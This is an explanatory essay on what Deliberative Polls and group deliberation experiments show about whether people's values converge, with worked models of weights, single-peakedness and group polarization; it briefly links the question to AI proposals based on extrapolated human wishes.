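# Deliberative polls and group deliberation experiments as evidence on whether values converge

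## What deliberation experiments measure and what agreement on values would mean

In a deliberation experiment, researchers have a group of ordinary people discuss a contested public question under structured conditions, and survey them before and after. The best-known format is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988 and first ran in Britain in 1994. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports over 150 polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, on subjects from Korean unification to the future of a football stadium. The organisers mainly want to know which policies the public would favour if it were better informed, but their data also bear on the older question of whether learning and talking bring people's values closer together. People who disagree about politics may believe different things about the world or care about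 different things, and it isn't obvious that deliberation would reduce differences in what they care about as well as in what they believe.

Some proposals for advanced AI would have a system act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". These proposals depend on whether values converge. A well-informed humanity might give such a system one fairly coherent set of wishes if people disagree mostly about facts. But if they disagree about what matters most, better information would not settle the disagreement, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's priorities.

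### Four things that can move

The first Deliberative Poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing what to do about rising crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports the results.

Participants' factual beliefs changed a lot. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from half before the event to 80 percent afterwards. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 percent.

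Their policy attitudes, meaning how far they favoured or opposed particular measures, also changed. Average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. Of 52 questions, nearly all about policy, 35 showed an average shift too large to attribute to chance. Average support for the death penalty barely changed (3.80 before, 3.79 after), but only 58 percent of participants gave the same answer both times, so many individual changes must have cancelled out.

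Framing, or which sides of an issue a person considers when judging it, is harder to pin down. Support for a suspect's right to remain silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19, and Luskin and colleagues suspect that new information was only part of the reason. Experts had asked participants to imagine themselves as the unjustly accused, which many had perhaps never done. Someone can respond to that by taking into account something they used to leave out, without learning any fact or changing any priority.

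A person's values are what she cares about for its own sake and how much weight she gives each concern when concerns conflict. The Manchester researchers expected values to change little, so they asked about them only once, before the event, and their data can't show directly whether values changed. One of the policy questions comes close to measuring this. When made to choose between the risk of convicting the innocent and the risk of letting the guilty go free, participants moved towards accepting the second (from 2.54 to 2.16). This shift could reflect a change in values, but a participant with unchanged priorities might also give the new answer if she came away thinking that false confessions are more common than she had supposed.

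A group's average view can change without its members moving closer to agreement. In Manchester, participants became less punitive on average, but their views also moved somewhat further apart. On an index of punitive attitudes running from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.597 to 0.537, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread, rose from 0.157 to 0.180.

### Values as weights

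A simple model keeps the four apart. Suppose that a person's support for a policy is a sum. For each consequence she considers, multiply how much she cares about it (a weight, w) by how good or bad she believes the effect will be (a belief, b), then add up the results:

support = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

In this weighted sum, the weights are a person's values and the b's are her factual beliefs. Framing determines which terms the sum includes. The total is her attitude toward the policy, which is what pollsters usually record.

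Ann and Ben are arguing about a wind farm. Both care about household costs and the environment, but Ann puts a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on the environment, and Ben does the reverse. Effects run from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Ann expects the wind farm to raise costs considerably (−0.5) and help the environment (+0.6), so her support is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.17, and she opposes it. Ben expects the same environmental benefit but a smaller rise in costs (−0.2), so his support is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.36, and he favors it.

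| Believed effects (cost, environment) | Ann's support | Ben's support |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion: Ann (−0.5, +0.6), Ben (−0.2, +0.6) | −0.17 | +0.36 |
| After good news on cost: both (−0.1, +0.6) | +0.11 | +0.39 |
| After bad news on cost: both (−0.6, +0.5) | −0.27 | +0.17 |

Now they spend a weekend with experts who persuade them both that the cost will be small. Ann changes sides, and a pollster would report that the two have converged, though neither has changed how much weight they give to the cost or the benefit. If the experts had instead persuaded them both that the cost was high and the benefit a little lower, they would have voted differently despite holding the same beliefs about both.

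With these weights and shared beliefs, Ann and Ben end up on opposite sides whenever the environmental benefit is between about 0.43 and 2.33 times the size of the cost. Outside that range, one effect is so much larger than the other that they agree despite their different priorities. So a group may agree after discussion because the policy happened to be clearly good or clearly bad, and that agreement may not extend to the next policy. If the wind farm's believed cost rose from −0.1 to −0.3, Ann would oppose it again.

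Ann could also have reached her new score of +0.11 without changing her beliefs, if her weight on cost had fallen from 0.7 to about 0.45 and her weight on the environment had risen by the same amount. A pollster who records only the total score cannot tell whether she changed her beliefs about wind farms or her priorities. To find out, researchers have to ask about both before and after deliberation.

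The model is crude. Some people think execution is wrong whatever it does to the murder rate, and no ordinary weight can represent that view. But the model is good enough to define agreement on values as having the same weights, and therefore reaching the same verdict under any beliefs the parties came to share. Agreement on policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting this demanding condition. For example, someone with exactly Ann's priorities who expected only a small cost would have disagreed with her and supported the wind farm from the start.

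The people who run these polls generally do not expect deliberation to change how participants weigh their values. According to *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of small-group discussion, participants get a better sense of what to favour "in light of their own values and interests", and so come closer to the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and thought. In this account, values are inputs to deliberation. Consistent with this, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) report in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* that, in several polls, participants' values and factual premises tended to predict their policy attitudes better after deliberation than before. Participants are working out more carefully which policies follow from their values and factual premises, and if they weigh values differently, this can just as easily drive their policy attitudes apart as bring them together.

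Discussion might more plausibly produce a weaker kind of agreement than shared values. In *Two concepts of agreement* (2002), the political theorist Christian List distinguishes substantive agreement from meta-agreement. People agree at a substantive level to the extent that they have the same preferences, and at a meta-level to the extent that they see the issue as lying along the same dimension. In List's example, which is close to Ann and Ben's, people may accept the same forecast of what a new industrial development would do to the environment and still disagree over whether that should outweigh the economic gain. If they can at least see that this trade-off is what divides them, they have meta-agreement. Meta-agreement can show up in survey data as single-peakedness, meaning that the options fall on one line and everyone likes them less the further they lie from his or her favourite.

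List (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* and concluded that Deliberative Polls tend to inform people and change their opinions but do not normally produce unanimity. People can reach meta-agreement, or agreement about what is at issue, and still never agree on how much weight each value deserves. Even good evidence of meta-agreement should therefore not count as evidence that values converge.

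### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin's starting point was a complaint that most respondents to ordinary polls have barely thought about the question before the interviewer calls, and that some make up an answer on the spot. Incentives explain much of this, since studying policy takes time and one vote hardly ever decides anything. Stanford University uses the social scientists' term "rational ignorance" for this problem. Referendums and primary elections have given the public more say without making it more reflective. Fishkin and Luskin wanted to combine political equality with deliberation. They sought equality through random sampling, which gives everyone the same chance of selection, and deliberation through a weekend of organised discussion.

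The organisers interview a random sample before mentioning the event. In Manchester, 869 people completed the first survey, a response rate of 74 percent. The interviewers then invited them to the event, offering £50, a good hotel and the chance to question politicians on television, and 301 came. Because the first survey also covered the people who stayed at home, Luskin and colleagues could compare them with the participants. The two groups differed significantly on 14 of 102 questions, and the only sizeable gaps were in knowledge of law and politics, where the participants knew somewhat more.

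Those who accept receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory board of interested parties typically checks for accuracy and balance. When they arrive, the organisers randomly assign them to small groups, which had ten to twenty members in Manchester. A trained moderator encourages shy participants to speak, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group discusses every major argument. The groups draft questions and put them to panels of experts and politicians who disagree with each other. The Manchester participants spent five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning panels, so "reflection" there meant about ten and a half hours of organised discussion.

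Some evidence supports the insistence on balance. At a Danish poll before the 2000 referendum on the euro, researchers surveyed participants an extra time as they arrived. In the weeks at home, supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts that suited the "yes" side, and opponents facts that suited the "no" side. Over the weekend, each camp learned more of the facts it had been avoiding. Fishkin and Luskin point out that this evidence comes from a single poll.

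At the end, participants privately fill in the original questionnaire again. They do not vote or have to reach a verdict. Many polls add a control group, a separate random sample that answers questions but does not deliberate.

Like a deliberative poll, a citizens' assembly brings together a small group chosen to mirror the population, but it meets over several weekends and its members vote on recommendations. They have to settle on something they can put forward together, so a large majority may reflect compromise or deference to whoever argued best, as well as conviction. The poll's private questionnaire gives clearer evidence on convergence because nobody gains by seeming to agree, although the assembly gives its members more time to deliberate.

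### Other explanations for a change

Suppose participants support prison less after deliberating than they did at the first interview. Discussion may have changed their views, but so may something in the news that shifted opinion across the whole country. The Manchester poll could not rule this out because it had no randomly assigned control group, which is one reason Luskin and colleagues call it a quasi-experiment.

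Being surveyed once can also change the answers a person gives the second time, perhaps because the first interview set her thinking. This is called panel conditioning. A control group interviewed only at the end can show the effect of the news but not of repeated interviews. For that, the control group must also be interviewed twice, as it was at Europolis, a European Union-wide poll held near Brussels in 2009. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, used a scale from 0 (put economic growth first) to 10 (combat climate change even if that hurts the economy). Between the first interview and a follow-up some months later, participants moved from 5.87 to 6.32, while the control group, which did not attend, moved from 5.56 to 5.80. Subtracting the control group's change reduces the participants' shift from 0.45 points to 0.21. Sanders estimates the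 effect of attending at 0.37 points after adjusting for starting views and personal background.

Selection bias is harder to correct. The Europolis organisers invited 600 people and 348 came, and at the first interview those who came were already friendlier to immigration than the control group (5.47 against 5.08 on a ten-point index). Statistical adjustment cannot correct for unmeasured differences such as open-mindedness, and Sanders concedes that people willing to give up a weekend for politics may be easier to persuade. This is a serious problem for judging whether values converge, because the people least likely to change their minds may be the ones who stay at home.

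Even a well-measured effect of attending may not come from discussion. Participants start reading the briefing, following the news and talking to their families as soon as they accept the invitation. On the Europolis climate scale, they moved from 5.87 to 6.29 before they arrived and reached 6.65 by the end, so more than half of the change came before the discussions began. Fishkin and Luskin count the weeks of anticipation as part of the treatment, which is reasonable for finding out what informed people think but doesn't isolate the effect of talking to opponents. A randomized trial described by J-PAL, a research network, tried to separate the components of the treatment, using one local issue that the press had covered heavily (an airport expansion) and one that participants had thought about far less (revenue sharing between towns).

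Finally, participants may give answers that they think will please the organisers, who have provided a free hotel and a friendly moderator, often with television cameras in the room. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009) reports Everett C. Ladd's objection that the "Hawthorne effect" was probably at work, meaning that people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. A private questionnaire hides a participant's answers from the rest of the group but not from the organisers. Questions about values are probably the most vulnerable to this bias, since few people want to tell their hosts that they care little about strangers they have just spent three days with. Asking again after participants have gone home gives some protection. In the final Europolis survey, two months after the European elections, three of the four main measures had slipped back from their levels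 at the end of the event, while the fourth, on attitudes to immigrants, had continued to rise.

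## The Texas energy polls and agreement on what a dispute is about

In the late 1990s, six electric utilities in Texas commissioned Deliberative Polls to find out how their customers wanted them to meet future demand for power. Participants ranked the options before and after a weekend of deliberation. In most of the polls, the options were conservation, new fossil fuel plants, new wind or solar plants, and buying electricity from elsewhere.

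Rankings, unlike average levels of support, can show whether people who want different things still see the options as lying along the same line. Researchers can therefore use rankings to test whether discussion produces this shared view, which Christian List calls meta-agreement. If discussion doesn't make values converge, those who hoped it would can still look for this weaker kind of agreement.

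### Majority cycles and how a shared line prevents them

Political scientists' interest in this began with a problem about voting. Suppose three people rank three options, x, y and z:

- The first prefers x to y to z.
- The second prefers y to z to x.
- The third prefers z to x to y.

Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer a different one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can also decide the result. If the group votes on x against y first, x wins and then loses to z. If it starts with y against z, y wins and then loses to x. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that problems like this make democracy less meaningful.

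Cycles cannot arise when preferences are single-peaked. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, give an example from energy policy. Coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner and more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still, so the options fall on a line from coal to gas to wind. People who like coal or wind best will put gas second, and people who like gas best can put either of the others second. With three options, single-peakedness requires only that nobody ranks the middle one, here gas, last.

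If an odd number of such people line up by their favourite option, from coal to wind, the middle person's favourite beats each of the others in a majority vote. It beats any option to its right because she and everyone on her left prefer it, and together they are more than half the group. The same argument works in the other direction. Her favourite is therefore a natural compromise, although the people at the two ends may disagree about coal and wind as strongly as ever.

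### Measuring how close a group comes

In a sample of two hundred people, somebody will always have a ranking that doesn't fit. List and colleagues therefore measure how close a group comes to being single-peaked. They find the line that fits the largest number of people, call that number m, and divide it by the size of the group, n:

S = m/n

In Condorcet's example, each option comes last for exactly one person. Whichever option goes in the middle of the line, the person who ranks it last does not fit, so S is 2/3.

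That is also the lowest possible value for three options when nobody has ties. For k options the minimum is 2^(k−1)/k!. A single-peaked ranking can be built from the bottom up by putting one of the two ends of the line in last place, then one of the two ends of what remains in second-to-last place, and so on. This takes k−1 two-way choices, so 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings fit any given line. By symmetry, each ranking fits the same share of all possible lines. On average, a line therefore fits that share of any group, and the best line fits at least as much. The minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five, so comparing raw values of S between issues with different numbers of options is misleading.

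A high S makes a cycle unlikely but doesn't rule it out. List and colleagues generated a million random sets of rankings over three options and found that the higher S was, the more often one option beat all the others.

### Thirteen issues in nine polls

List and colleagues calculated S before and after discussion for thirteen issues. The issues came from the six Texas polls (identified below by utility), a British poll on the monarchy, an Australian poll on whether to become a republic, and a poll on two local issues around New Haven, Connecticut. They sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had already received.

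They also measured substantive agreement, using only first choices. The index is calculated by squaring the share of people who put each option first and adding up the results. It equals the chance that two people drawn at random have the same favourite, so it is 1 if everyone agrees and 1/k if first choices split evenly among k options.

| Issue | Salience | Options | S before | S after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
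|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, SWEPCO | Low | 4 | 0.405 | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.369 |
| Electricity policies, CPL | Low | 4 | 0.389 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.336 |
| Electricity policies, WTU | Low | 4 | 0.374 | 0.496 | 0.543 | 0.276 |
| Electricity policies, Entergy | Low | 4 | 0.640 | 0.691 | 0.440 | 0.409 |
| Electricity policies, HL&P | Low | 4 | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| Electricity policies, SPS | Low | 4 | 0.559 | 0.649 | 0.346 | 0.359 |
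| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | Low | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
| Electricity goals, SWEPCO | Moderate | 5 | 0.237 | 0.362 | 0.247 | 0.291 |
| Electricity goals, CPL | Moderate | 4 | 0.444 | 0.579 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| Electricity goals, WTU | Moderate | 5 | 0.243 | 0.330 | 0.286 | 0.246 |
| Airport, New Haven | High | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 | 0.553 | 0.501 |
| Head of state, Australia | High | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.385 | 0.475 |
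| Monarchy, Britain | High | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 | 0.482 | 0.487 |

On average, S rose by 0.101 overall, by 0.141 on low-salience issues and by 0.116 on moderate-salience issues, but fell by 0.006 on high-salience issues. List and colleagues had expected this pattern because people have already talked a lot about an issue that has been in the news for months.

The number of options may explain part of this pattern, though, because all three high-salience issues had three options and none of the others did, which left S less room to rise on them. List and colleagues roughly correct for this by measuring how far S lies above its minimum as a fraction of its possible range. The ordering stays the same, with average changes of 0.212, 0.149 and −0.014. Because there were only three high-salience issues, I consider the link to salience no more than plausible.

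Substantive agreement rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. In the SWEPCO poll, 69 percent of those who named a first choice beforehand wanted wind or solar plants. Afterwards, 51 percent put conservation first, 29 percent wind or solar, and 13 percent fossil fuels. Participants were less united after deliberating, yet more of their rankings fitted a single line. So the rise in S can't be just a by-product of people coming to want the same thing.

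The Australian poll, by contrast, showed both the largest gain in agreement and the largest fall in S on any of the thirteen issues. Among participants with a first choice, support for a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21 percent before discussion to 64 percent afterwards. Rankings barely changed among people who had declined to attend, and a directly elected president remained the majority's choice among them.

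On every issue, one option already beat each of the others before the weekend began, so discussion did not have to break a cycle to produce a winner.

The tables also suggest that part of the Texas result came from people forming opinions, which is a real effect of deliberation but different from coming to see an issue the way others do. In the SWEPCO poll, only 149 of 232 participants had a first choice among the policies beforehand, while 224 had one afterwards. Someone who is indifferent among all the options fits no line, so S rises when people who had no ranking acquire one. If everyone who fitted the best line also had a first choice, 63 percent of those with a first choice fitted it before the weekend and 58 percent afterwards. The same rough calculation turns the rises for CPL and WTU into small falls and leaves Entergy flat. HL&P, SPS and New Haven's revenue sharing still show clear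 rises, as do all three sets of goals.

### Learning, copying and the New Haven experiment

Participants' rankings might also have become more orderly because they copied positions from politicians and parties, which tend to offer ready-made ones along a familiar line. A person can adopt such a position without thinking much about the issue. List and colleagues tested this on the ten of thirteen issues where they could split participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. S rose by an average of 0.147 among those who ended with more knowledge and 0.052 among those who ended with less, and the more knowledgeable group had the larger rise on all ten issues. On the high-salience issues, S rose by 0.081 in the more knowledgeable group and fell by 0.106 in the other, which explains why it hardly changed on those issues overall.

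This is decent evidence against pure copying, but it isn't conclusive because nobody assigned people to learn more or less. Those who finish a weekend knowing a lot may also be better at noticing which positions go together.

A randomized trial on airport expansion and revenue sharing, run within the New Haven poll of March 2002, gives firmer evidence that the sessions themselves matter. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, randomly assigned sixteen small groups to one of two schedules. Eight groups, with 64 people, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight, with 68 people, did the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire at the first interview, after the morning session and at the end of the weekend.

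By the midday survey, both halves had received the same invitation and briefing papers, had the same weeks to talk to their families and spent a morning in discussion, so they differed only in the topic they had discussed. On revenue sharing, S rose from 0.47 to 0.78 among those who had just discussed it and from 0.56 to 0.63 among those who had discussed the airport. By the end of the weekend, after the airport group had also discussed revenue sharing, its S was 0.84 and the other group's was 0.76. Attitudes followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had discussed revenue sharing that morning moved 0.313 points from local control towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, and the others hardly moved (−0.012).

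The airport results were much weaker. S began at about 0.8 in both halves and changed little in either. Attitudes to the airport shifted before the midday survey, but Farrar and colleagues could not distinguish the shift among people who had discussed the airport from the shift among those who had not. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

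So for an unfamiliar issue, the sessions produced most of the change in S, and the briefing papers and conversations at home produced little. The experiment doesn't show which part of a session caused the change, because each session combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts. An expert who lays out the options from full local control to compulsory sharing might be enough to make everyone see them in that order.

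### What meta-agreement requires

A high S shows that rankings fit a line, and meta-agreement is supposed to explain why. In List's account, people first settle on a common dimension, then place the options on it in the same order, and finally each pick a favourite and rank the rest by their distance from it. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, conclude that each step demands a great deal.

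If everyone cared only about productivity and agreed on which policies were productive, they would rank the policies identically, which would be substantive agreement. To disagree along a common dimension, people need a pair of values that they all regard as opposed, such as productivity and fairness. They must also place the policies in the same order along that dimension, which requires them to mean the same thing by "productivity" and "fairness" and to hold the same beliefs about what each policy would do. Ottonelli and Porello point out that a lot of political argument is about these meanings and beliefs. People who share a goal disagree about which policy serves it, and feminists, libertarians and conservatives who all favour "gender equality" mean different things by the phrase.

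They object that the notion's defenders define it ambiguously, sometimes meaning only the first step and sometimes all three, and that the full version leaves little room for people who see the world differently. They do not call the notion incoherent. Substantive agreement may even be easier to reach. Liberals and several kinds of feminists have supported gender quotas for different reasons, without first agreeing on what equality is.

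Part of this criticism does not apply to the Texas research. List and colleagues never required unanimity, and an S of 0.80 on revenue sharing means that a fifth of the participants had rankings that did not fit the shared ordering. They also accept that rankings can become single-peaked without meta-agreement. But this makes S a weaker test of meta-agreement than it first appears, because either shared understanding or copying can produce the same value.

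It can also come from facts alone. As before, Ann puts a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on the environment, and Ben does the reverse. A third person, Cara, weighs the two equally. All three believe that coal scores +1.0 on cost and −1.0 on the environment, and that wind scores −0.6 and +1.0. The table shows how they rank the options under two beliefs about gas.

| Shared belief about gas (cost, environment) | Ann | Cara | Ben | S |
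|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor compromise (0, −0.2) | coal, gas, wind | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal | 2/3 |
| A good compromise (+0.5, +0.4) | gas, coal, wind | gas, wind, coal | wind, gas, coal | 1 |

When the three learn that gas is a better compromise than they had thought, S rises from its minimum to its maximum of 1. None of them has changed how much weight they give to cost or the environment, and they were already weighing both, so they haven't discovered a new dimension. S can be 1 whatever mix of priorities people have between cost and the environment.

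### Simulated groups and early speakers

Researchers have also used computer models to study whether talk makes rankings more orderly. In 2021 Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published a model in which simulated people, or agents, take turns announcing how they rank three options. After each announcement, every listener moves to a ranking between her own and the speaker's. How far she moves depends on how much weight she gives the speaker and herself.

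In this model, the effect of discussion on single-peakedness depends on how the agents handle ties. Under two of the three ways of measuring the distance between rankings, an agent who prefers x to y and hears someone say the opposite tends to become indifferent. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy found in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* that strict single-peakedness became less common after discussion under those two measures. A looser version, which allows several equal favourites, became more common under all three.

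The results also depend on how strongly agents favour their own opinions. In *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Sahrani (2025) replicated the model with 51 agents and no ties in their initial rankings. When agents gave their own view less than about 0.73 of the total weight, no cycles remained under any of the distance measures. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, deliberation under one measure could create cycles in groups that had started without them. Above about 0.85, S fell to about its minimum under the other two measures.

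This was a replication of the simulations, so it neither confirms nor undermines the results from the polls. Sahrani also argues that the model has no "meta" level, since the agents announce rankings and never consider what the options have in common. I think this is the main reason to be careful with the model. Agents who keep moving towards each other soon reach or approach consensus, and their rankings become orderly because they have become similar. In the Texas polls, S mostly rose while agreement on first choices fell, so S must have risen for some other reason.

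Sahrani built a second model in which agents also exchange views about where candidates stand on the issues. The agents' rankings quickly became more single-peaked. But on data from a real Deliberative Poll, the model predicted individuals' final opinions less accurately than assuming that nobody had changed their mind. Sahrani concluded that the model was too simple to describe human deliberation.

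In the later simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, the group's final ranking ended up much closer to the first speaker's original view than to other members' views, which raises a concern about fairness. On a scale where 100 is the greatest possible distance, speaking first brought the result 21.7 points closer to an agent's original view, while being the most influential member brought it only 2.4 points closer. This happens because the second agent has already moved towards the first by the time she speaks, so the group hears only one opinion that nobody else has influenced. This anchoring was stronger in runs that ended with more single-peaked rankings. If real groups work this way, some of the apparent order in their rankings may depend on who happened to speak first.

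However, the effect shrank to 4.7 points when agents gave their own opinions at least as much weight as anyone else's, which is probably closer to how people behave. The agents also exchange no reasons, although Rafiee Rad and colleagues suspect that reasons given early would carry extra weight too. They suggest splitting participants into small groups as a remedy, which Deliberative Polls already do. The sixteen groups in New Haven had sixteen different first speakers, and it is hard to see how they could have pulled everyone onto the same line unless they already shared it. A shared briefing document or expert panel is a more likely anchor for a whole poll.

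### Ranking goals instead of policies

Three of the Texas polls also asked participants to rank broad goals, such as keeping costs down and protecting the environment. These rankings are the closest the data come to measuring values. S rose in all three polls, by 0.125 for SWEPCO, 0.135 for CPL and 0.087 for WTU, so participants' priorities became somewhat more orderly. Agreement on the most important goal rose by 0.044 for SWEPCO but fell by 0.019 for CPL and 0.040 for WTU, so on average their priorities became no more alike. Nearly everyone named a top goal both times, so the rises in S don't come from people forming a ranking for the first time.

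Participants' priorities changed a lot, though researchers tend to treat priorities as stable. In the SWEPCO poll, the share who put using renewable resources first fell from 37 to 16 percent, while the share who put avoiding dependence on any one resource first rose from 15 to 45 percent. In the WTU poll, the share for meeting everyone's basic electricity needs fell from 42 to 26 percent, and the share for securing an adequate supply for the present and future rose from 15 to 33 percent. In all three polls, the goal that beat every other in majority comparisons was different after the weekend.

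But several of these goals are means to other goals. Hardly anyone wants renewable energy for its own sake. In the CPL poll, renewables fell from 45 to 27 percent of first choices while environmental quality rose from 14 to 34 percent, and their combined share barely changed (59 percent before, 62 percent after). Those participants may have cared about the environment all along and stopped treating renewable energy, one way of protecting it, as the goal. The SWEPCO results are harder to explain this way, because the combined share fell from 51 to 32 percent. Even so, "avoiding dependence on any one resource" sounds like a lesson about running a power grid, which someone could learn without caring less about clean air.

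After discussion, the best-fitting line for CPL ran from creating jobs through low cost and environmental quality to renewable resources. This order makes sense as a scale from economic to environmental concerns, and 58 percent of participants had priorities that fitted it. The best line for WTU ran from cost through adequate supply, basic needs and environment to avoiding outages. This order has no obvious meaning, and only a third of participants fitted it, though that is still well above the minimum for five options.

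## Like-minded groups in Colorado and Finland, and mixed groups in 21 polls

Most people at a Deliberative Poll spend the weekend with others who disagree with them, but a lot of political talk is among people who already agree. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that such talk tends to push a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. They call this group polarization. The name is a little misleading, because members of a group that polarizes usually end up closer to one another.

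### From risky choices to a "law"

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people to advise the characters in short written dilemmas. In one, an engineer could keep a secure job or move to a new company that paid better but might fail. Each person privately wrote down the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should move. A group then discussed the dilemma and agreed on an answer. The groups accepted more risk than their members had on average, although they became more cautious on a few dilemmas. Psychologists called the move toward risk the "risky shift".

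Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect extended beyond risk. They had French secondary school students, who viewed Charles de Gaulle favourably and Americans unfavourably, discuss both. Afterwards, the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the finding into political theory. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) called it "a striking empirical regularity" that deliberation moves groups towards a more extreme version of what their members already thought. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Sunstein (2000) accepted that the groups in Fishkin's polls do not systematically polarize. He attributed this to their unusual setting, in which participants receive material with claims of fact and value on each issue.

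### Arguments and comparisons

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization, and either mechanism could produce it alone. According to the persuasive-arguments explanation, members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side, so the new reasons they hear from each other mostly favor leaning further that way.

Suppose four neighbours lean towards a wind farm. Each knows two arguments for it that the others don't, and all four know the same argument against it. Each person's support is the number of arguments for, minus the number against, divided by the total, so everyone starts at (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Once they have shared their arguments, all four know eight for and one against, and their support rises to (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78.

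In a mixed group, two opponents replace two of the neighbours. Each opponent knows two arguments against that the other doesn't, and both know the same one argument for. If the two camps have no arguments in common, the four people together know five arguments on each side, and everyone ends at zero. The neighbours reason the same way in both groups, and only the arguments they hear are different.

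According to the social-comparison explanation, groups can polarize without exchanging any arguments. People like to hold the view that their group admires, and often to hold it a little more strongly than the average member. Suppose that five people rate their support for the wind farm at 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8 out of 10. Each wants to be at least one point above the average, and each is content because they assume that the others average about 5. When they share their ratings, they learn that the average is 7. The three below 8 move up to it, so all five are now at 8. If they had only wanted to match the average, they would all have moved to 7, and the group would have homogenized without polarizing.

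Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found evidence that both arguments and social comparison shift opinions, with generally larger effects from arguments. The difference matters for judging convergence because people who move because of arguments have learned something, even if it was one-sided, while people who move because of comparison have only adjusted to the group. Researchers can't distinguish the two using only a questionnaire that asks for opinions before and after discussion.

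### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. The researchers recruited liberals in mostly liberal Boulder and conservatives in mostly conservative Colorado Springs, and formed ten groups, usually of six. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately, spent about 15 minutes on each issue trying to reach a group answer, and then recorded their private opinions again.

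The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. On the climate treaty, the conservatives started roughly neutral and ended up opposed. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, also report that opinions became significantly less diverse among the liberals and among the conservatives. This held even for the anonymous answers, so participants were not just conforming in public.

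So agreement rose inside the groups while the two cities moved apart. This is possible because the variance of opinion in a whole population (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. The table gives an invented example with three people in each city, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | City A | City B | Standard deviation within each city | Standard deviation overall |
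|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.63 | 2.58 |
| After | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 3.11 |

The spread within each city halves, and the spread across all six people grows by a fifth. Before the discussion, one person in each city answered 5. Afterwards, nobody gives the same answer as anyone in the other city.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what people would want on reflection by watching them deliberate. A researcher who visited only Boulder would have seen opinion converge on support for the treaty, while one who visited only Colorado Springs would have seen it converge on opposition. Each would have had good evidence of convergence but could not have generalised from it.

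The experiment was small and all its groups were like-minded, so it cannot show how the same people would have behaved in mixed groups. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, recruited nationally representative samples of British party supporters and assigned them to discuss a policy issue either with their own side or in a mixed group. The discussions were between strangers on Zoom, and de Kleer notes in *Echo Chambers Polarize* that they lasted only half an hour. Even so, the like-minded groups ended up more polarized than the mixed ones, both on policy and in how they felt about the other party.

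The Colorado groups also had no briefing papers, moderators or rules of discussion. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that outside administrators or independent sources of information might have changed the result.

### Adding rules in Finland

In spring 2012, researchers in Turku, Finland, gave like-minded groups most of what the Colorado groups had lacked. They first asked adults in the region 14 questions about immigration and combined the answers into an index from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They dropped the people near the middle and randomly assigned volunteers from the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups of four restrictive and four permissive members, or a control group that only filled in surveys. The 207 people who turned up on the day formed ten permissive, five restrictive and eleven mixed groups.

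The organisers showed everyone a short presentation of basic facts, leaving out contested subjects such as crime. The groups then talked for a little over three hours. A trained moderator read participants the rules, which were to respect other opinions, give reasons for their own and stay open to other points of view.

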